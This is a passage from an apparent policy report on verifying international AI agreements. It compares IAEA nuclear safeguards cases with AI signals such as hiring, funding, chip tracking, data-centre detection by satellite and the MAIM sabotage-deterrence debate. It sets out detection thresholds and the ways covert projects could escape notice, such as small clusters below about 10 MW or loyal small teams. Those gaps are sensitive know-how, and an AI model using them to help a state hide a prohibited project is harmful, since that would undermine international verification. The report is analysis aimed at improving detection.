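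*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* proposes a mathematical version of acquisition path analysis. The method represents a state's nuclear capabilities as a network, ranks every plausible path through it, and then considers the state's options for cheating or complying alongside the agency's plans for detecting cheating. It considers them together because a state that knows inspectors are watching the shortest path may choose a longer one.

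Path analysis has mostly redistributed inspections instead of adding more. For almost all the states whose plans the IAEA revised, the expected number of annual field visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, so the agency needs such savings.

An AI verifier could also list the paths a state might take, such as building a new laboratory, using the staff of an existing company, or improving an open model. Steps that several paths share, such as assembling people who have carried out large training runs, would deserve the most attention. The IAEA's time classes would be of little use, however, because the earliest public traces of DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral appeared between 7 and 18 months before their first major models, and the IAEA would class all three as near term. A verifier would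 need classes measured in months, and would have to update them whenever cheaper training methods or more capable open models shortened a path.

### How often the agency can give a clean result

The strongest result the IAEA can give is the *broader conclusion* that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws it only if it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or work. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states, of which 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or work. That year it carried out more than 3,150 verification activities at over 1,380 facilities and other locations, according to its annual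 report.

The European Union's figures for 2025 are almost the same, with 75 states holding the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. The total under safeguards has since reached 192 states, according to *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden). Nearly three decades after the Additional Protocol became available, the agency can give this assurance for little more than half of the states that have accepted the protocol. An unfinished evaluation does not imply wrongdoing, and some of these states joined recently. Still, an AI agreement that promised to confirm within a year or two that states had no covert programmes would be promising far more than the IAEA can.

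In 2024, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 15 states. These states had an old form of a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. That form suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. The exemption was meant to save effort where there was little to check, but without an initial report the agency has nothing to compare other evidence with. An AI agreement that excused small developers from declaring anything would create the same gap for small projects, which are already the hardest to find.

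### Egypt and South Korea

The IAEA discovered Egypt's undeclared nuclear work largely through Egyptian scientists' own publications. In 2004 the agency's analysts found openly published papers by current and former staff of the Egyptian atomic energy authority suggesting that Egypt had worked with uranium without reporting it. Inspectors asked about the papers, visited laboratories and took samples.

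In February 2005 the director general reported that Egypt had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in its research reactors and had failed to declare tens of kilograms of uranium compounds. He called the repeated failures a matter of concern, but the agency found no sign that Egypt had separated plutonium. Egypt said it had understood its reporting duties differently. The board did not find Egypt in non-compliance.

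Published papers were less important in South Korea's case. The agency had reportedly noticed publications on separating isotopes with lasers and asked to see the laboratories, but South Korea refused. Separately, the agency had found traces of plutonium in environmental samples from an old research site. In August 2004, a few months after its Additional Protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 g of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. It also admitted separating a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had learned of the laser experiments while preparing its new declaration.

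That explanation may be self-serving, but it is plausible, because a duty to declare forces a government to ask its laboratories what they have been doing. The duty also makes it riskier to conceal past work, since South Korean officials knew that inspectors would soon have the right to visit the laser laboratories, and admitting to an experiment is much less embarrassing than being caught.

### Natanz and Dair Alzour

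Published papers did much less to expose programmes that governments were determined to hide. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. American intelligence was reportedly already watching Natanz. In December a Washington research institute published satellite images and identified Natanz as a probable centrifuge plant. Agency officials first visited in February 2003, and samples later revealed particles of enriched uranium that Iran had not accounted for.

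Iran did not necessarily break its safeguards agreement by building the Natanz plant in secret. Under the reporting rules it then followed, a state had to provide design information only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new facility. The IAEA had asked states years earlier to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them, but Iran agreed only after the plant's existence became public. Iran's clearer violations included testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

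Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour was even better hidden. Israel bombed it in September 2007, but the United States did not give the agency its intelligence, which included photographs from inside the building, until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up another building. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits to related sites. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The agency was still working on the case in October 2025, when UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025) reported renewed inspection efforts in Syria.

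The Egyptian scientists published because they did not consider their work secret, while the engineers at Natanz and Dair Alzour published nothing that revealed the sites. Papers can therefore help inspectors find work that a state has neglected to report, but are a poor guide to work it has ordered people to conceal. With AI, papers might expose a university group that had misunderstood a research ban, but would be much less likely to expose a covert laboratory, which could also erase its models long before inspectors arrived.

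### The dispute over tips and unequal treatment

The agency used to inspect similar facilities in much the same way everywhere. Over time it moved towards assessing each state as a whole and choosing its checks accordingly, an approach known as the State-level concept. Russia was the most prominent critic from around 2012, and several other governments shared some of its concerns. The critics worried that politics might influence officials in Vienna if they could decide that one country needed more inspections than another. Uniform rules might waste effort, but they let every state see that it was treated the same as its neighbours.

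The critics also objected to the agency's use of intelligence from member states. A government could supply false information about a rival, or true information only about its enemies. The accused state might never see the evidence. This worry was reasonable, since American claims about Iraq's weapons had turned out to be wrong less than ten years earlier. Some governments also argued that the agency's staff had changed the system without proper approval from the member states.

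In a long clarification in 2014, the agency replied that it chose its checks based on technical and legal facts about a state, such as its nuclear facilities and the type of agreement it had signed, and that it tested information from third parties before relying on it. The IAEA now says its procedure lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination" and leaves every state's rights and obligations unchanged. It has explained the procedure to 25 members of the board. Experts from thirteen states, including Russia, helped define the standard times for secret plants.

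Standard times limit the analysts' discretion, because two countries with the same facilities should get the same estimates. However, by mid-2025 the agency had applied the refined procedure to only 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It has not yet extended the procedure to states without that conclusion, where accusations of bias seem most likely. Even a fair ranking of paths leaves open how the agency should treat information that one member state provides about another.

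The best way to check a doubtful tip is to find evidence that does not depend on whoever supplied it. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that Turquzabad and two other places had been part of an undeclared programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and reported that Iran had still given no credible explanation.

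An AI verifier would find it harder to check tips this way. Uranium can leave traces in a building for years, but a team of twelve researchers can take its work with it when it leaves. An inspector might still find chips, logs or a witness. If the inspector found none of these, the accusation would still rest on intelligence that the accused state would have strong reason to reject.

### Why people and money do not balance like plutonium

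The consistency check should work for AI, since it needs only a declaration and something to compare it with. If a company has declared 40 people who train models and its next paper lists 90 authors, a verifier can ask about the other 50. They may be data annotators, like many of the people credited on DeepSeek's papers. The verifier would learn more about the company from a good explanation, and could justify a visit if the explanation was poor.

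Scher thinks that the IAEA's practice of collecting scientific papers "can cleanly adapt" to public AI research. Collecting AI papers does seem feasible, but checking them for violations would be harder. An analyst who reads a paper that reveals undeclared uranium knows that something is wrong. Most AI papers describe methods with many lawful uses, so an analyst would need a precise definition of banned research, and Scher leaves open what it should cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats open sources only as a less robust supplement to its six main methods of verification.

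Nuclear accounting has no real equivalent for people, money or papers. A verifier could keep a similar balance of a company's staff, adding recruits to the opening headcount and subtracting departures, and would notice if twelve researchers were missing. But the headcount would not reveal a researcher who worked on the company's permitted product in the morning and did banned research in the afternoon, whereas a kilogram of plutonium in a sealed store cannot also be in a bomb. Researchers can also teach colleagues what they know, so the same knowledge can be in several places at once.

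Money can be balanced only within one set of accounts. An auditor could find that a declared company was missing $50 million, but not that its government was paying for a second laboratory from another budget. Publications cannot be balanced at all, since nobody has to publish a paper to train a model. There is also no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, below which a discrepancy is unlikely to matter much. The number of people a dangerous project needs is uncertain and may be falling.

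Matching declarations would therefore give much weaker assurance than a balanced plutonium account. They would mainly help verifiers explain innocent signals. In the earlier hiring example, only 7% of flags were right. If declarations let verifiers explain four in five innocent cases, 29% of the remaining flags would be right. Some covert programmes would declare a false explanation. If a quarter of them did so successfully, verifiers would flag 6 real programmes instead of 8, and 23% of flags would be right, still three times the share without declarations.

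### What an AI declaration would have to contain

Scher expects organisations with a significant risk of doing banned research to declare themselves to the verifiers. Possible measures include registering permitted but sensitive research in advance, keeping records that inspectors can request, and reviewing papers before publication. Registration would make papers much more useful to verifiers, who could match each published experiment to a registered plan and ask about any without one.

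The other signals need figures of their own to be compared with. A declaration could cover them as follows.

| Signal | What the developer would declare | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Technical staff by skill and project, with arrivals and departures | Job adverts, author lists, professional profiles |
| Funding | Sources of money, including transfers within a corporate group, and spending on staff, data and computing | Company filings, suppliers' accounts, bank reports |
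| Data | Large purchases, contractors, and the names and purposes of crawlers | Suppliers' order books, website logs |
| Queries to other models | Accounts used and the purpose of large-scale use | The other developers' records |
| Publication | Research topics, embargoes and projects that have ended | Papers, conference programmes |

The declaration's definitions would matter as much as its headings. If one company counted annotators as technical staff and another did not, verifiers would spend time on differences that only reflected how each company counted. The first declaration should also cover the previous few years. Otherwise, a state could hide a team just before the agreement began and report the smaller number as normal.

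Natanz shows the risk of requiring declarations too late. If developers had to report a model only shortly before its release, a state could assemble the whole project legally and in secret. Developers should have to declare a project when they approve its budget or assign its first staff. Annual updates, which the Additional Protocol requires, would also be too slow, because a company could be founded and release a model between two of them. Quarterly reports would burden developers more, but most large companies already prepare accounts that often.

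Governments as well as companies would have to submit declarations. A ministry with its own laboratory would submit the same kinds of figures as a private developer, and each government would sign a statement that it had listed every project it funded or knew about. A dishonest government would sign anyway, but the agreement could make an incomplete declaration a violation in itself. The verifier would then have to prove only that an undeclared team existed and worked on a listed subject, not what the government meant to do with the results. The agreement could also make refusal to answer a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define a lack of cooperation as a procedural violation, and notes that in nuclear non-proliferation it can count as a sign of a real violation.

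Developers would object that these declarations contained their most valuable plans. A list of who worked on what would help competitors recruit staff, and a list of data purchases would show which skills the next model is meant to have. The verifier could ask only for totals at first and have each developer deposit the details with it in an encrypted file on the day of the declaration. The developer would hand over the key only if outside evidence contradicted the totals. It could not change the file after depositing it, so inspectors would see what it had recorded before it knew what they would ask.

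## Comparison with chip and energy signatures

Verifiers cannot account for researchers or money the way they account for plutonium, but they can come much closer with chips, because factories make a countable number of them and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. A large training run also needs power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. These physical signs are probably the best evidence of a very large project but are weak evidence of a small one.

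### Tracing chips from the factory

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten explain how a treaty could exploit this concentration. Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory, then follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If they could not track a factory's output, production there would have to stop.

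Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and new training methods could let many modest sites work together as one large one. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Alternatively, chips could prove their location by answering messages from servers around the world. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This method is vulnerable because anyone who extracted the secret key inside a chip could send its answers from somewhere else.

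Nobody tracks chips this closely today, but researchers can trace most of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, they would have nearly the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists. That is a rough upper limit for a single hidden cluster, but the missing chips more likely belong to many small owners.

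Knowing the owner does not establish the location, and some sources identify only a country. For example, the chip-import database described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. It could show that a country has more chips than its known companies seem to use, but not which laboratory has them.

### Finding a data centre from above

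Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find and measure AI data centres. They usually learn of a site from news, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Three features together distinguish it from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need a permit to run them. The application may give details that a photograph cannot, such as the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

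The analysts then use the type, number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers need:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

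No such check is available for most sites. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The analysts had adjusted the model using the same data, so this test is slightly generous. Analysts can also misidentify equipment, as they once did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the size of the building. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

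On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Earlier that year, Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15%. The list has grown since then, but their figure is a share of chips, not computing capacity. Large new sites tend to have more powerful chips, so the share of computing capacity would probably be higher even for the same list.

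### How small a site can satellites find?

Computing hardware varies so much that researchers often measure it in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough to run 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

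Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore seems to have contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. There is also a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of each size with the time it would take to train two models, assuming the same chip efficiency as in the earlier funding example.

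| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Time to train one of the most powerful models of 2024 | Time to train Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 8 years | Over 300 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1 month | 3 years |
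| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same equipment in much larger numbers | 3 days | 4 months |

A site below the limit can produce a capable model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, so that cluster would have needed only about 2 MW. DeepSeek had other chips, and a building that housed them all might have been easier to see.

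Electricity records can help identify data centres when images do not, because a data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency miners also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records.

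All these figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot exclude hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of that size could train a model on the scale of Grok 3 in about four months.

Developers with less efficient chips need larger sites for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers and a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts. An analyst who knew Horinger's power and assumed it had chips like those in Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. At Horinger's efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Export controls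 that keep the best chips out of China may therefore make Chinese data centres easier to find.

### Research that needs only a few chips

Satellites would not find a small group testing a new idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing used in the original experiments for 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that about half needed less than eight H100s. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a site that satellites can reliably detect. The researchers who invented the transformer used a single machine whose eight older chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

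A quarter of the innovations took almost no total computation to develop, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run. Some still required many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, much of the later checking that an idea still helps in a large model, secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI, and everything after pretraining. The research as a whole therefore took more computing than his figures suggest. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Scher notes that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at small and large scale, so a hidden group might eventually need a larger cluster to learn which of its ideas were worth using.

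The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year. Barnett projects that if this continues, developing the median new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. This would make such research more expensive, but a cluster of that size needs only about 1 MW, so it would probably still go undetected by satellite.

Chip and energy signatures depend on how much equipment a group has, so they can miss small groups. Evidence from hiring and publications doesn't reliably fill this gap, but it depends on who the researchers are, so outsiders might still notice a small group with well-known members.

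### Chips and energy beside the other signals

In the table, M marks entries based on data, and the others are judgements. The lead times for chips, hiring, money and publications come from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Xiaomi.

| Signal | Smallest programme visible | Lead time | Ease of hiding | False alarms | Use to an analyst | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Unclear, as many chips have no known owner (M) | 2–16 months (M) | Hard for new chips, easier for old stock | Many, such as cloud services | High | High if a treaty requires a count |
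| Data centres and energy | About 10 MW if nobody hides it (M) | Up to 2–3 years before a site opens (M) | Hard for very large sites | Hundreds of ordinary data centres above 10 MW (M) | High for large projects | High with inspections |
| Hiring | A dozen linked departures | 6–18 months, at three of four developers (M) | Easy with existing or unknown staff | Many | Good for choosing whom to watch | Good for asking questions |
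| Money | A hardware purchase of perhaps $10 million | 6–9 months, at three of four (M) | Easy within a state budget | Many | Moderate | Moderate with bank reports |
| Data | A large order, seen mainly by the supplier | No reliable figure | Easy for a state with its own data | Many | Low, higher with suppliers' help | Moderate with suppliers' records |
| Publications | A group that normally posts about 12 papers a year | 2–7 months for a first paper, at three of four (M); unknown for silence | Fairly easy if staff keep publishing | Very many | Low alone | Low alone |

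The lead times for chips overstate how well physical monitoring worked, because outsiders learned about the early chip stocks at DeepSeek, xAI and Xiaomi from press reports, not from satellite images or customs records. Without those reports, the chips might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The lead time for data centres is measured differently, since it ends when a building opens, and the developer still has to train a model there.

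Hiring gave about as much warning as chips did, but a covert programme could hide its recruits more easily than ten thousand new chips. The number of data centres above 10 MW is a count of places that an analyst might have to rule out, not a false-alarm rate.

A verifier can also count the chips at a declared site one year and recount them the next. But an intelligence analyst with no right to enter the site may learn more from an engineer who is willing to talk.

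### What verification proposals rely on

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. They counted how many proposals included each kind of measure but did not rank the kinds by importance.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
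| Whistleblower protections | 5 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 4 |
| Monitoring of researchers' employment | 2 |
| Financial intelligence | 2 |

Support for the last two measures is even weaker than it looks, because Aaron Scher co-wrote both of the proposals that include employment monitoring and one of the two that include financial intelligence. None of the categories covers data purchases or publications. But Koopmanschap and Barten were studying agreements that work by controlling hardware, so their selection was likely to favour chips. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify research restrictions gives an informal order of priority for finding covert projects, which begins with whistleblowers, followed by intelligence gathering and interviews.

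The usefulness of physical evidence also depends on what a treaty bans. The strictest of the eight proposals would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the two most permissive would ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup>. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the lower limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the higher one. Satellites might therefore be adequate for the permissive treaties but far too weak for the strict one.

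That safety margin may not last. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, the hidden site could match the capability of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model in about eleven months instead of eight years, without breaking the treaty's limit on computation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, gives people a larger role. It proposes six layers of verification. Three involve hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. The hardware layers still need substantial research,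 and a determined state could probably get around them today. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on the three layers that involve people.

Those layers need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie. The layers may also fail together, because a small, loyal staff would weaken all three at once. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of exposing a project, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, but with this shared weakness the combined chance could be little better than 50%.

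Hiring records could help verifiers decide whom to interview, although they are not one of the six layers. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would exclude most of the small research groups in Barnett's study.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also act on this evidence without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a state that had it alone might be able to overpower every rival. Sabotage could escalate in steps, from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If governments knew that rivals could see and disable their projects, they would have less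 reason to race.

MAIM's threat works only if rivals can tell which projects are dangerous. In AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that they often could not. MAIM's proponents suggest watching what scientists are doing, but Arnold thinks they rely too much on chips, computing power and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. A government could attack a harmless project, or miss a new model design that gave its rival a decisive lead.

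Arnold adds that progress may be too sudden for observers to keep up, and that many laboratories in different places would be hard to watch at once. Spying could make matters worse, because a rival cannot easily tell whether spies are trying to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which used much less computing power than comparable American models. It supports his claim that counting chips can lead analysts to underestimate a developer, but it is weaker evidence that progress will be invisible, because so much about DeepSeek was already public.

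Other critics share the concern about observation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM's red lines, the developments that would provoke sabotage, are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because governments that fear a sudden breakthrough will be tempted to attack early. They say MAIM would reduce that danger by having states discuss their red lines, inspect each other's data centres and begin with mild forms of sabotage. They also argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that under most projections, rivals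 would have months or years to respond after AI research becomes fully automated.

The reply does not show that governments could see a red line being crossed, though it convincingly answers anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would make the race safe. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at fully automated AI research, but a data centre used for such research might look the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions. The project might also hire few people, so rivals would probably need an informant, access to its computers or an inspection to detect it.

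Escalating in steps helps with uncertainty, because a government needs less evidence to demand an explanation than to launch an attack. The rival's answer, or its refusal to give one, then provides more evidence. This works only if the government is willing to wait, which it may not be if it believes the rival is weeks from superintelligence.

### From a lead to a building

Press reporting helped Epoch AI's analysts find an Amazon data centre in Mississippi. The New York Times had alerted them to Amazon's sites in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County. In satellite images of the county, they saw a large area of newly cleared land with buildings that could be data centres. The buildings matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI could confirm the discovery from the images, but without the press reporting the analysts might not have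 looked in that county.

That lead concerned the data centres themselves. A lead from hiring would be vaguer but could narrow a search in the same way. For example, a country might have 20,000 buildings large enough to conceal a 10 MW data centre, but only one that does. Analysts have a program that recognises 90% of data centres and wrongly flags 2% of other buildings. If they ran it on the whole country, it would wrongly flag about 400 buildings, so any one flag would have only about a 0.2% chance of being right.

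An analyst then notices that several engineers who have run very large clusters have moved to the same town, which has 100 of these buildings. The engineers may have moved for some other reason, so the analyst puts the chance that the data centre is there at 50%. The program would wrongly flag about two buildings in the town, and each flag would now have about an 18% chance of being correct.

Next, the analyst obtains electricity records. If 90% of data centres and 10% of the innocent buildings that the program flags have steady demand, a flagged building with steady demand would have a 67% chance of being the data centre. That would probably justify requesting an inspection, but it would be far too uncertain to justify sabotage.

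The electricity records may be less helpful than this suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent evidence, but a cold store has both large chillers and steady power demand because it needs constant cooling. If half of the wrongly flagged buildings had steady demand, the probability would be only 29%.

Even if the building turned out to be a data centre, the analyst might not know who was using it or what for. Epoch AI often has this problem with sites it has measured in detail, because AI companies rent computing from cloud companies under secret agreements. But if the engineers had previously trained large models, and researchers who had worked with them were also moving to the town, the building would be more likely to contain a training project than an ordinary cloud service.
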